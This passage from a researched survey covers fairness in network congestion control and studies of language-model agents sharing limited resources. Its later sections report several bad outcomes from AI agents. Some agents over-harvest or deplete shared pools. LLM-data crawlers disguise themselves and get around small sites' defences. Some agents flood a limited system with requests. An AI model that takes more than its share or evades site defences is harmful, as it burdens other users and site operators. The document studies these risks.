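| 45 | 9.5 / 47.6 / 42.9 | 10 / 45 / 45 | none |
| 80 | 7.1 / 35.7 / 57.1 | 10 / 45 / 45 | 44% |
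| 160 | 4.5 / 22.7 / 72.7 | 10 / 45 / 45 | 72% |

With a single queue, the third flow gains at the others' expense by sending faster, but with fair queueing it gains nothing above 45 Mbps and only loses more of its own packets. In the two-flow game, where a flow that was aggressive alone got 90 instead of 50, it would now get 50. An aggressive flow can still use capacity that another flow leaves idle, such as after a Cubic flow cuts its window, but the other flow gets its share back as soon as it has packets to send.

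Fair queueing also removes most of the need for flows to interpret congestion in the same way. With separate queues, the two flows that sent at 1000/d and 4000/d Mbps for a queueing delay of d milliseconds would each get 50 Mbps, instead of 20 and 80. The first flow's queueing delay would settle at 20 milliseconds and the second's at 80, so the more aggressive policy would mainly delay its own packets. For the same reason, a Cubic flow that fills its own queue no longer starves an Astraea flow of bandwidth.

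Rüth, Kunze and Hohlfeld (2019), in *An Empirical View on Content Provider Fairness*, tested live traffic from six major content providers in a home-user setting. Some of the providers' controllers produced very unequal shares. FQ_CoDel, which combines fair queueing with early action against long queues, reduced the imbalance.

### What fair queueing leaves open

A router that divides bandwidth equally among flows can give a download with five flows more than a download with one. *Prudentia* (Philip, Athapathu and colleagues, 2024) ran pairs of live Internet services against each other over an emulated home link. The file-sharing service Mega, one of those tested, opens up to five BBR flows at once. On a 50 Mbps link, a OneDrive download competing with Mega got 4 Mbps, 16 per cent of its fair share of 25 Mbps. If Mega's five flows and OneDrive's one were always active, fair queueing would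 raise OneDrive's rate only to 8.3 Mbps, a third of its fair share.

In a separate test, a Dropbox download got 33 per cent of its fair share against five ordinary BBR flows. The six flows were already splitting the link equally, so per-flow fair queueing would not have changed the result. A router can instead keep one queue per customer, so that opening more connections takes no capacity from other customers. People in the same household would still compete within their shared queue.

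A router also can't make a sender use its turn. If Orca treats the added delay of a longer path as queueing delay and slows down, other senders get its share. Fair queueing doesn't stop a sender from filling its share of one link with packets that a later router will drop. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying About CCA Contention* (Brown, Kothari and colleagues, 2023) adds that bursts from one flow can make other flows' delay vary even under fair queueing.

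All of this also requires fair queueing at the bottleneck. A home router with fair queueing cannot help if the queue forms in the provider's equipment. Limiting the router to slightly less than the speed of the provider's link makes the queue form in the router instead.

### Explicit signals and L4S

Instead of enforcing an allocation, routers can send it to the senders. In the scheme that Charny and colleagues propose, each sender regularly sends out a control packet containing the rate it wants. Every switch on the path calculates an advertised rate

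μ = (C − C_R) / (n − n_R)

where C is the link's capacity and n the number of flows on it. The n_R flows whose recorded rates are no higher than the advertised rate use C_R between them. If the control packet asks for more than μ, the switch lowers the figure to μ. The packet then returns to the sender with the lowest rate that any switch on the path allows.

If we ignore control traffic, μ starts at 33.3 Mbps for the three flows above. The first flow requests 10 Mbps, so μ rises to (100 − 10) / (3 − 1), or 45 Mbps. The requests for 50 and 80 Mbps are both reduced to 45. Charny and colleagues proved that the rates converge to the max-min allocation from any starting state once the flows, their demands and their routes stop changing.

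These senders don't have to guess how many competitors they have. But every switch must keep a list of its flows and their last known rates, and a sender that ignores the answer faces no penalty unless the switches also enforce it. The scheme mainly suits networks that set up connections in advance, which the Internet does not do.

Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) requires fewer resources. A router marks packets instead of dropping them, and the sender slows down when the receiver reports the marks. A mark does not specify a sending rate or identify the flow that caused the congestion.

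L4S (low latency, low loss, scalable throughput) builds on these marks. It combines senders such as TCP Prague, which respond to frequent marks, with a router that keeps one queue for them and another for ordinary traffic. *Comcast L4S Field Trial Update* (Livingood, 2023) explains that in cable networks the two queues share the same capacity and have equal priority. A classifier chooses each packet's queue by reading header fields that senders can set, so a controller could label its packets for the low-latency queue and then ignore the marks. Queue protection can move such a flow to the ordinary queue, but it is optional.

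L4S therefore separates two kinds of traffic without guaranteeing each flow a share. In 2026, Ware and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search for the network settings in which TCP Prague and Cubic harmed each other most. In the worst case for long flows, three Prague flows caused three Cubic flows a relative harm of 0.26, which means that Cubic flows able to fill the link on their own kept 24 per cent of it instead of half. The worst case for BBR was 0.81. The separate queues did not fully protect Prague either. One short Cubic flow noticeably reduced the data that a long Prague flow could download, and Prague recovered slowly because of its additive increase.

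Deployment is well under way in American cable networks. Livingood's *Dual Queue Low Latency Networking Update* (2026) reports that Comcast had enabled its low-latency dual queue in more than 10 million homes by March 2026, and that cloud gaming accounted for the most traffic. The Desk (2026) reported that Charter began rolling out L4S on its Spectrum network in May 2026. In an IETF (2025) meeting chat, Livingood wrote that the mobile operator T-Mobile had just announced plans to deploy it.

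The benefits Comcast reports are in delay. *Dual Queue Low Latency Networking Update* (Livingood, 2025) gives a downstream latency under load of 18 milliseconds for the low-latency queue in Comcast's network. Better queue management had also cut the 99th percentile of downstream latency from 65 to 33 milliseconds. Neither figure measures how evenly flows share the capacity.

### Limits per customer

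Internet providers already limit customers' speeds for commercial reasons. They sell plans at different speeds, and customers who could exceed the speed they bought would have less reason to upgrade. A provider can enforce the limit by policing, which drops traffic above the limit, or by shaping, which queues it. Brown and colleagues cite a study that found policing on 7 per cent of measured paths. Shaping is harder to detect from outside. Cellular networks also isolate users from one another.

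If two neighbours each have a 100 Mbps plan and the network behind them can carry 200 Mbps, neither can take the other's bandwidth, however aggressive their controllers are. This protection lasts only while the provider has enough capacity for all active users. When it does not, the 100 Mbps limits do not determine how the available capacity is divided.

Many providers set the limit with a token bucket. Permission to send data accumulates at a fixed rate, and a customer can save it and use it all at once. A customer who has accumulated a megabyte can occupy a 1,000 Mbps link for about 8 milliseconds. This burst respects the average limit but causes jitter for everyone else. In the worst pattern, the jitter is enough to make two Vivace flows share bandwidth very unequally.

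Some networks also have circuit breakers, which monitor traffic and slow or end a flow after detecting excessive congestion. Duke and Fairhurst expect a well-designed controller to slow down before a breaker intervenes.

### How often controllers compete

Brown and colleagues argue that, because of this isolation, competition between controllers rarely determines how much bandwidth a flow gets. Controllers compete only when at least two flows share a queue at a bottleneck and last long enough to affect each other. Providers isolate their customers and often upgrade the links between networks to keep traffic below 60 to 70 per cent of capacity. Most flows are too short for their controllers to matter, and most bytes belong to video, which needs limited bandwidth. Even streaming a video game takes only 20 to 30 Mbps.

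If this is right, much of the unfairness researchers have measured between learned controllers would have little effect on the public Internet. Designers should then worry less about fairness and more about links whose speed keeps changing.

There is little direct evidence. Brown and colleagues examined 9,894 speed tests from June 2023. They discarded 5,761 with too few data points, 4,008 in which the application or receiver had limited the flow, and 90 that seemed to use cellular links. Only 35 remained, and most of those had few large changes in throughput.

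These filters could also have removed real contests. A flow counted as application-limited if the application had held it back even briefly. A test counted as cellular if its RTT varied by at least 100 milliseconds, which a Cubic flow filling a deep buffer can also cause. Brown and colleagues say that the data cannot settle the question. They propose sending probe flows that vary their rate and checking whether other traffic responds, but have so far demonstrated this only on an emulated link.

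Prudentia provides the main evidence that unfair sharing still deserves concern. Philip and colleagues tested links of 8 and 50 Mbps, with a 50-millisecond RTT and a single queue. They chose 50 Mbps because the median connection in more than half of the world's countries is about that fast. Across the pairs of video and download services, the losing service got on average 72 per cent of its fair share. On the 8 Mbps link, 22 per cent of the losing services got half their fair share or less. Competition from Mega or Netflix also raised the loading time of YouTube's home page on the 8 Mbps link from 8 seconds to about 21.

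When the link's capacity rose from 30 to 50 Mbps, YouTube's throughput in competition with Dropbox fell. The two services shared the link fairly only above 70 Mbps.

The two studies share an author, Justine Sherry of Carnegie Mellon University, and conflict less than they seem to. Philip and colleagues created every contest they measured, so their results show how unequal sharing can be when services compete, but not how often services compete. They do not present their averages as typical of the Internet. Brown and colleagues accept that two large downloads in one home can compete. Prudentia also supports part of Brown and colleagues' argument, because YouTube uses BBR and was still among the least aggressive services. On the slower link, most services got more than their fair share against YouTube, probably because its video player is designed to favor a steady picture over the highest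 possible rate.

Controllers are therefore most likely to compete on a slow or busy connection within one household, where per-customer limits have no effect. Data centres are different because one operator controls both the senders and the network. Google, for example, allocates bandwidth centrally on its private long-distance network after applications report how much they need.

### How the IETF judges new controllers

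Where the network does not separate flows, other users depend on whoever designed the controllers. Besides comparing a new controller's harm with that of the standard ones, the IETF's guidance of March 2025, which Duke and Fairhurst edited, lists other tests to consider before publishing the controller as a standard or as an experiment:

- Evaluators should examine how copies of the controller share a link, although equal rates may mean little for short flows or flows with different demands.
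- They must test it with a single queue that drops packets only when full, and should test it with other kinds, including FQ-CoDel and L4S.
- They should check that it still works after a large change in the path's minimum delay.
- They should explore what happens when other senders, receivers or routers break the rules.

A controller must also avoid causing heavy, sustained loss. The first version of BBR caused such loss when several of its flows shared a buffer smaller than about 1.5 BDP. When congestion persists, a sender should either stop or slow to one packet per round trip and then leave longer and longer gaps between packets.

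The guidance does not mention learned controllers, but its criteria apply to them unchanged. Orca would have trouble with the delay test, since its rate collapsed when the base RTT jumped. Other parts of the guidance fit neural networks less well. Duke and Fairhurst want independent teams to implement a specification, because this can expose hidden assumptions. A second team that copies a policy's weights also copies its assumptions, and a team that retrains the policy may get a different controller.

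The IETF cannot stop anyone from deploying a controller, as the spread of Cubic and BBR showed, but it can withhold publication. According to Ware and colleagues, the IETF will not standardise BBR's third version until it coexists better with Cubic. Outside criticism has had some effect. BBR's first version did the most harm to long Cubic flows at around 25 Mbps and 10 milliseconds, and the third version did 81 per cent less harm there. On fast links with long RTTs, the two versions did about the same harm.

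### What each approach costs

Relying on well-behaved senders requires no new equipment, but someone has to keep testing them. Prudentia needs about 13 days to test almost 80 pairings of its 12 services at two link speeds. Twice as many services would make 300 pairings. Testers cannot safely skip any, because the results for some pairs do not predict the results for others. On the 8 Mbps link, Dropbox got its fair share against Cubic, as did New Reno against Dropbox, but New Reno got only 60 per cent of its fair share against Cubic. Results also go out of date when software changes. An update to the Linux kernel changed how BBR shared with three other services, although both kernels supposedly contained the same version of BBR. A company that regularly retrained its policy would have to repeat the tests each time.

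Fair queueing avoids this work because it does not depend on how the controllers behave. It requires a separate queue for every active flow or customer, and new software or equipment wherever bottlenecks occur. Brown and colleagues consider it "cheap and easy to implement", and say that a software implementation is fast enough for most home connections. Fair queueing is therefore easiest to deploy on home connections, which is also where it would help most if controllers compete mainly there.

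Enforcement also lets the network operator decide who counts as one user and which traffic to slow. Brown and colleagues cite a study that found 77 provider-application pairs in which the provider throttled the application's traffic. They ask whether such rules are principled and equitable, but outsiders can hardly judge that while providers keep the rules private.

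## Language-model agents that take too much from a common pool

A network link is a common-pool resource, meaning that many can use it and whatever one takes leaves less for the others. Language-model agents draw on similar pools, such as a shared computing budget or an online service with limited capacity. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes many AI assistants that call one rate-limited service, each for a different user. If too many call it freely, it slows down for everyone. Like senders on a link, the assistants are anonymous and cannot negotiate. Their requests come too quickly for users to approve one by one, so each user gives a general instruction and leaves the rest to the assistant.

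*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) quantifies this kind of slowdown for five agents that share a server, which cuts everyone's allocation when total demand passes a threshold. If each agent requests 8 units of computing power, or 40 in total, each gets a performance of 8 × (20/40)² = 2. By the same formula, requests of 4 each would give everyone 4. If one agent then raised its request to 8, it would get 5.6 and the others would get 2.8 each. But if all five were requesting 8, an agent that went back to 4 would get only 1.2. The agents therefore face the same dilemma as two senders on one link.

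### Strategies written by language models

Willis and colleagues asked three of the smaller commercial language models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write either selfish or collective strategies for such situations. The prompts used four synonyms for each attitude. Each model first described a strategy in words and then turned it into Python code. This produced 512 strategies per model and attitude for each of three games, for a total of 9,216. Running code costs much less than querying a model in every round, so the researchers could test groups of up to 256 players. Developers can also read the code and reject it before deploying it.

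Each game lasts 20 rounds. In every round, each player chooses whether to cooperate, knowing only how many others cooperated in the previous round.

- In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it. The contributions double, and all players share the result equally.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives two units if at least half the group gives up one unit each.
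- In the common-pool game, players harvest a stock that grows back.

If the common-pool game has n players and a stock of S, a player who cooperates takes S/(2n) and one who does not takes S/n. When m players cooperate, S′ = S · m/(2n) remains, and the next round's stock is

S_next = S′ + 2S′(1 − S′/k), up to a maximum of k

where k is the capacity of the pool. Willis and colleagues set it to 4n and started with a full pool.

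With four players, the pool holds 16 units. If all four cooperate, each takes 2, and the remaining 8 grow back to 16. If one of them takes 4 instead, 6 units remain and grow back only to 13.5, so a cooperator's harvest in the next round falls from 2 to about 1.7. Even if everyone cooperates from then on, the stock needs several rounds to recover, and each player harvests about 0.7 units less in total. The player who took more still gains about 1.3 units overall, while each of the other three loses about 0.7. If all four take 4 units in the first round, the pool is empty and never recovers.

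The same instruction produced different levels of cooperation in different models. Willis and colleagues ran every strategy against all possible sequences of opponents' choices in a shorter four-player version of the games. In the common-pool game, GPT's collective strategies cooperated 67 per cent of the time, Claude's 51 per cent and Gemini's 33 per cent. Results also varied with the synonym used in the prompt. When the prompt used the word "collective" itself, all three models wrote common-pool strategies that were closer to their selfish strategies than to the ones they wrote for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial". Two users who both ask for restraint can therefore get different amounts of it, much as two controllers can send at different rates in response to the same delay.

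### When users copy whoever earns more

Users may choose assistants by their results, as some operators choose controllers by throughput. Willis and colleagues simulated this among 512 users, who began with different models and attitudes. In each generation, every user played four games in random groups and then compared payoffs with one other user. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, user i copied user j's model and attitude with probability

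1 / (1 + e^(−(payoff of j − payoff of i)))

A user copied an equally successful peer half the time, rising to 73 per cent of the time when the peer's lead was as large as possible. Even this weak preference for more successful peers can transform a population over 2,000 generations. The table gives averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare is the players' total payoff, rescaled so that 0 per cent is the lowest total a game allows and 100 per cent is the highest.

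| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

In the common-pool game, a player can get between 4 and 42 units over the 20 rounds if everyone behaves alike. Welfare of 15 per cent corresponds to about 10 units per player, and 91 per cent to about 39.

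Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to chance groupings of cooperative players. If 40 per cent of users choose a collective attitude, each of them has a 6.4 per cent chance of being in a group of four where the other three are also collective. Such a group earns more than most, so other users copy its members. In a group of 64, the chance that all 63 others are collective is practically zero.

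Under these rules, a player also gives up more by cooperating in a large group. A player who contributes one unit to the public good gets half of it back in a group of four, but only 0.03 in a group of 64. In the common-pool game, a player who takes 2 extra units in the first round later loses about 0.7 of them in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64. The experiment changed how much cooperators give up and the chance of cooperative groups together, so it cannot separate their effects.

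The 91 per cent welfare in the common-pool game was largely due to Gemini. By the end, 84 per cent of users had Gemini, about half of them with a selfish attitude, but in groups of four even its selfish strategies preserved the stock fairly well. When the researchers made users four times as sensitive to differences in payoff, the share of users with a collective attitude fell from 56 to 12 per cent, yet welfare rose to 94 per cent. In groups of 64, welfare stayed between 1 and 26 per cent in all three games at every sensitivity the researchers tried.

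These simulations leave out several things that could help. Players have only two choices, so they cannot ease off gradually as an AIMD sender does. Their code can react to earlier rounds, but nobody can rewrite it during a game if it works badly. The model of imitation assumes that users learn one another's payoffs and can switch freely, although real users may stay with a familiar assistant. Willis and colleagues therefore present the results as signs of risk, not forecasts. Mostly selfish groups also did poorly when the researchers fixed the mixture of strategies in advance, so their poor results do not depend on imitation.

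### Depletion without a selfish instruction

Agents can also exhaust a pool when their instructions sound harmless. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) told four copies of one model to keep their own electricity supply running. Each agent acted for a customer who needed 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night and had a daytime surplus of 7.25 kWh. That left 2.75 kWh to take from a shared reserve, or 11 kWh for all four. The reserve held up to 60 kWh and started half full, the level at which it refilled fastest.

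The prompt included a warning that the reserve was finite and that heavy use could reduce its future capacity, but no instruction to preserve it. The agents could not communicate, and they made each decision from the current state, without a record of earlier rounds. In the main experiment, only the refill rate varied. The table covers GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, with ten runs of 24 rounds for each model and refill rate. The reserve gap is the average shortfall below the level at which the reserve refills fastest, as a fraction of that level.

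| Fastest refill per round (kWh) | Customers' total need (kWh) | Reserve gap, range of model averages |
|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 11 | 0 |
| 11 | 11 | 0 to 0.005 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.132 to 0.355 |
| 9.17 | 11 | 0.394 to 0.576 |

At the slowest refill rate, the agents emptied the reserve in 29 of the 30 runs. The customers then had to take electricity from the utility grid, at least 93 per cent of it in the last 12 rounds, so the agents' early requests reduced their own later supply.

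Small savings could have prevented this. At the slowest rate, total need exceeded the fastest refill by 1.8 kWh, less than 5 per cent of the 40 kWh that the customers used each night, and the agents could switch off some demand. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that a single planner could keep the reserve at the level at which it refilled fastest, and that purely self-interested customers could too if they weighted each round's service at 95 per cent of the previous round's. At 90 per cent, the calculated reserve ran down about as far as the models' reserves did.

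Self-interest alone therefore does not explain the depletion. The agents acted as if they were impatient, but poor planning, a misunderstanding of how the reserve refilled or a failure to coordinate could produce the same pattern. More reasoning cut Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102 but made no significant difference for GPT or Grok.

Unlike such a reserve, a network link has its full capacity available again as soon as senders slow down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an intermediate case, in which a team of agents shares a fixed pool of credits for an online service and the pool refills every morning. No agent has a reason to save credits, so the pool can run out early, but overuse on one day does not reduce the credits available the next. The same work notes that people have sustained commons through monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that grow with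 repeated violations.

### Conversation, shared reasoning and votes

Much of the research on whether language models can agree on such limits builds on GovSim, a simulation introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024). In its best-known scenario, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to 100 tons, so each agent can catch 10 tons a month indefinitely. If they catch less, they forgo fish that would have grown back, and if the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. The agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it.

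Across this and two equivalent scenarios, the best of the 15 models, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53.3 per cent of runs. Most models never did. Conversation reduced overuse by 21 per cent, and the resource lasted longer when the prompt asked agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell to 33.3 per cent.

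*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) reports much better results, but under rules that gave agents less reason to take too much. When four agents had equal power, five of the six models in the main comparison preserved a similar pool in every run. The agents also received equal shares of whatever they left in the pool, so an agent that took one more unit gained 1 point but lost 0.75. One of the five successful models was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the rules probably explain part of the improvement. When one agent could choose last and take everything that remained, only GPT-4o still preserved the pool in every run, and GPT-5 never did.

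GovSim remains difficult when the agents cannot talk to one another. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran it with five copies of one Qwen model. With an ordinary reasoning prompt, the pool lasted an average of 26.5 per cent of the 12 rounds, or just over three. Three prompts that had agents predict one another's behaviour gave averages from 16 to 47 per cent. Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first.

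In their own prompt, Yuan and colleagues asked each agent to work out how to divide the resource from facts that all the agents could see, and the pool then lasted 85.2 per cent of the rounds. Like Astraea's method, this one benefits from the agents being copies, because agents that reason alike tend to arrive at the same division. Agents with different reasoning styles may not, although Yuan and colleagues expect later rounds to bring them closer together.

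In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let GovSim agents make binding rules. After discussing the fishery, the agents proposed laws as short Python programs. Software tested each law, and those that won a majority vote stayed in force. Every agent needed 7 units of fish per round. If its catch and savings fell short, it starved and left the game for good. Rehm counted a run as a success if it lasted 12 rounds and no agent starved. Each result below comes from 40 runs, five with each of eight models.

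| Fishery | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|
| yields 50 units a round, agents need 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| declines until it yields 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| declines until it yields 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

The gain in the abundant fishery is suggestive at best, because its p-value rises from 0.035 to 0.211 after correction for Rehm's six comparisons.

A yield of 28 can feed only four agents, so a catch limit could not save all five. The agents often proposed laws that would remove a member, but voted them down. Across the three fisheries, 35.4 per cent of proposed catch limits passed, compared with 1.6 per cent of laws whose test run named the agent to be removed. In the poorest fishery, a starting treasury of 100 units raised the success rate to 27.5 per cent, mostly because the agents voted to share it out. Extended reasoning raised the rate to the same level, but all of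 those successes involved removing members.

### Crawlers and small websites

All of these experiments have a known set of players, but a website's operator often cannot tell who is using the site. Willis and colleagues cite SourceHut, a small code-hosting service that has struggled with crawlers (programs that download web pages) collecting training data for language models. In January 2025, SourceHut (2025) reported disruption that took two weeks to resolve. It logged the whole period as downtime, although its countermeasures partly contained the problem.

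Another incident in March lasted a week. This time SourceHut (2025) blocked several cloud providers, including Google and Microsoft, because so much of the traffic came from their networks. It then made some visitors' browsers solve a small computational puzzle before loading a page.

Drew DeVault of SourceHut wrote in *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face* (2025) that the site was having dozens of brief outages a week and that he was spending 20 to 100 per cent of his time on the crawlers. They ignored robots.txt, a site's file listing what crawlers may fetch, and requested pages that took a lot of computation to produce. The requests came from tens of thousands of addresses, and no address sent more than one in any period that he and his colleagues measured. A per-address limit would have let all of them through, and per-flow fair queueing has the same weakness.

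Willis and colleagues describe the overload as an accidental result of crawlers competing for data, but DeVault thought the crawlers were deliberately disguising themselves as ordinary visitors and adapting to each new defence. SourceHut's *git.sr.ht disrupted by LLM crawler botnets* (2025) reported severe slowdowns in December. The following June, SourceHut (2026) temporarily disabled many of its pages after crawlers again got past its defences.

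PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026) describes similar trouble at another small site, a database of American donors. In one week the site served 1.28 million pages, but its visitor statistics, which leave out most bots, recorded only 5,977 page views. On one day in April 2026 it received 3.6 million requests from 361,844 addresses, or about ten from each. Not all of this traffic came from AI companies, but the site's owner found that Anthropic's crawlers read 35,000 pages for every visitor that Claude sent to the site.

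Crawlers are an imperfect parallel to the experiments, because most are probably conventional programs rather than language models choosing a strategy, and SourceHut's reports do not establish how many separate operators were involved. But the incentive is the same, since a crawler's operator gets the data while the site and its other visitors bear most of the burden. A quota would limit that burden only if the site could link requests to their operators. SourceHut could do this for users who logged in, and it let them skip the puzzle.

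## Language-model agents that crowd, stall or override one another

Agents that share a resource under a quota must still decide which part of it to use, whose job comes first and when to leave another user's work alone. Wrong decisions can waste much of the resource, even if no agent is greedy. Identical rules give two AIMD flows equal shares because each flow can adjust its rate in small steps. An agent that must choose one of two servers can't adjust in this way, so identical rules can send every agent to the same server.

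### Nine agents and two servers

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each language-model agent one job to finish before a deadline. The larger of two servers had failed and then recovered, but the status report still listed it as down. In the main test, nine jobs remained with one round left, and all nine agents saw a record showing that a request to the larger server had just succeeded. That server could take six jobs, and the smaller one could take two. The agents chose at the same time and could not communicate.

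If m agents choose the larger server and b choose the smaller one, they complete

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

jobs. Nine requests to the larger server complete 6 + 0 = 6 jobs, because it rejects three while the other server stands idle. Seven requests to the larger server and two to the smaller complete 6 + 2 = 8, which is all the servers can do. Crowding doesn't serve the individual agents either. If the other eight all choose the larger server, the ninth has a 6/9 chance of finishing there and would be certain to finish at the smaller one.

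Four of the five models still sent all or nearly all their requests to the larger server and completed about six jobs. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, used both servers but sent 147 of 216 requests to the smaller one and completed 4.88 jobs on average. Claude Haiku 5.5 kept crowding the larger server even when told in its prompt that nine agents were waiting.

The agents had identical prompts, so each chose the larger server with the same probability. The best probability is 0.74, and even then chance variation limits the average to 7.40 jobs. Ezaki and colleagues tried to make the identical agents act differently, which computer scientists call symmetry breaking, by adding a number between 0 and 1 to each prompt without saying what it was for. The table gives the average number of jobs completed.

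| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The last two columns come from the same prompts, grouped differently. Sol chose the larger server about 74 per cent of the time in both, but agents that shared a number tended to choose the same server. In 17 of the 24 groups that shared a number, they all chose the larger server, and in the other seven most of them chose the smaller one and completed only two to four jobs. In an earlier test with a different number for each agent, Sol never chose the smaller server when its number was below 0.7, but did so in 44 of 66 cases when it was higher. Sol was in effect using the number to draw lots, without being told to. Haiku ignored the numbers, so a developer can't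 assume that a remedy that works for one model will work for another.

Under a prompt that assigned agents with numbers below 0.22 to the smaller server and all others to the larger one, Haiku and Sol followed the rule exactly and completed an average of 7.46 jobs. They fell short of eight because the number of agents below 0.22 varied from group to group. A weaker rule, which left agents with higher numbers free to choose, helped Haiku but lowered GPT-6 Luna's average from 6.25 to 5.25, because many of Luna's free agents also chose the smaller server.

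The harm from crowding depends on the deadline. If nine agents all choose the larger server with two rounds left instead of one, they finish six jobs in the first round and the other three in the second, so all nine jobs finish in time.

### Identifiers, warnings and floods of requests

Giving agents different numbers may not be enough if the numbers resemble one another. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), groups of four agents each decided whether to take part in a task, and the group's penalty was

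(f − 1/3)²

where f is the fraction that took part. Each prompt also contained an identifier, a long string of digits and letters. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash mostly treated the identifier as a number and took part if it was in the lowest third of the possible range.

When each agent had its own random identifier, this worked about as well as independent random choices, which have an average penalty of 0.056. With one shared identifier, about nine groups in ten were unanimous and the penalty rose to around 0.2. The worst result, a penalty of nearly 0.4, came from a common type of identifier that begins with its creation time. Four agents created in the same millisecond had different identifiers with the same leading digits, all near the bottom of the range, and more than 90 per cent of agents took part.

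Telling the models to choose at random and independently of the others only partly helped, since 61 to 69 per cent of the groups with a shared identifier were still unanimous. A private random number worked much better. In all 768 decisions, three models took part exactly when their number was below one third. Ezaki and colleagues therefore recommend that trusted software generate a fresh random number for each decision, instead of leaving the model to find one in its inputs.

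Asking agents to think about one another can make crowding worse. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes 50 copies of GPT-5.4-mini that chose between two roads every day. If n of N drivers use a road, the trip takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, so an even split takes 60. When a daily message named the previous day's less crowded road, trips averaged 64 minutes. When the researchers added a warning that many drivers would probably see the message and switch to that road, the average rose to 95 minutes.

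About 96 per cent of the agents now stayed on the crowded road, often explaining that they expected others to switch. This pattern lasted for all 100 rounds, even though with 47 drivers on one road and three on the other, a driver on the crowded road could cut its travel time from 95.2 minutes to 26.4 if it were the only one to switch. The warning was harmful because everyone received it. In groups of 20, travel time averaged 65 minutes when only five agents received the warning and the rest received the previous day's travel times, compared with 71 minutes when nobody received the warning.

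Groups of people given the same warning stayed close to an even split. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80. In such a mixture, the agents' uniform choices mainly hurt the users they represent. Claude Haiku and Gemini also became less willing to take the emptier road after the warning, but unlike GPT-5.4-mini's groups, theirs did not settle on one road.

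Agents also converge when they have far more than two options. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that 18 of 30 agents that started work on the same software simultaneously chose the same name for their separate copies of the code. In another experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. The result resembled the congestion collapses of the 1980s.

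### Different models and scarce capacity

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that whether mixing models from several developers reduced the crowding seen among identical agents depended on how scarce the resource was. Seven agents, each running a small language model, repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for one to six of them. Each model predicted the next round's demand from recent demand, and separate software turned the prediction into a probability of trying to use the resource. In some versions, each agent also learned by trial and error how strongly to follow or go against its model's prediction.

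The mixed population with learning overloaded the resource more often than the simplest baseline when there was room for three agents or fewer, and less often when there was room for four or more. Johnson attributes the reversal to the size of the blocs that formed. In a version where agents could sense and join others with similar tendencies, they typically sorted themselves into two opposing blocs of three, with one agent left on its own. A bloc of three overloads a resource with room for two but fits into one with room for four.

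The title doesn't mention that the baseline's designer gave its agents the right rate in advance. Each agent tried to use the resource with probability C/N, where C is the capacity and N the number of agents. The language-model agents knew neither number. With seven agents and room for one, the baseline's rate is 1/7, and by the binomial formula it overloads the resource 26 per cent of the time, compared with 91.5 per cent for the version with blocs. Much of that gap may come from knowing C and N rather than from intelligence making agents perform worse.

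Leaving places unused is also a problem, because it wastes capacity. When there were more than four places, average demand in the version with blocs stayed at three or four. With five places, the baseline's average demand is five, so it overloads them by chance 36 per cent of the time. Some of the more elaborate agents' apparent success therefore came from leaving places empty.

Commercial models did badly even when they knew how many agents and places there were. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), four agents competed for two places. Larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds, and smaller ones in 53.8 per cent. Deciding by coin flip would overload it in 31.25 per cent. The runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities that the prompts gave the agents, so model size may not explain the gap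 between larger and smaller models.

### When nobody decides what comes first

Spreading demand is not enough when some jobs matter more than others. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a coordinator, which was a single agent serving every user, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. In one of the paper's four settings, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that a language model produces. The users' messages indicated how important each job was, but the agents never saw the values used for scoring.

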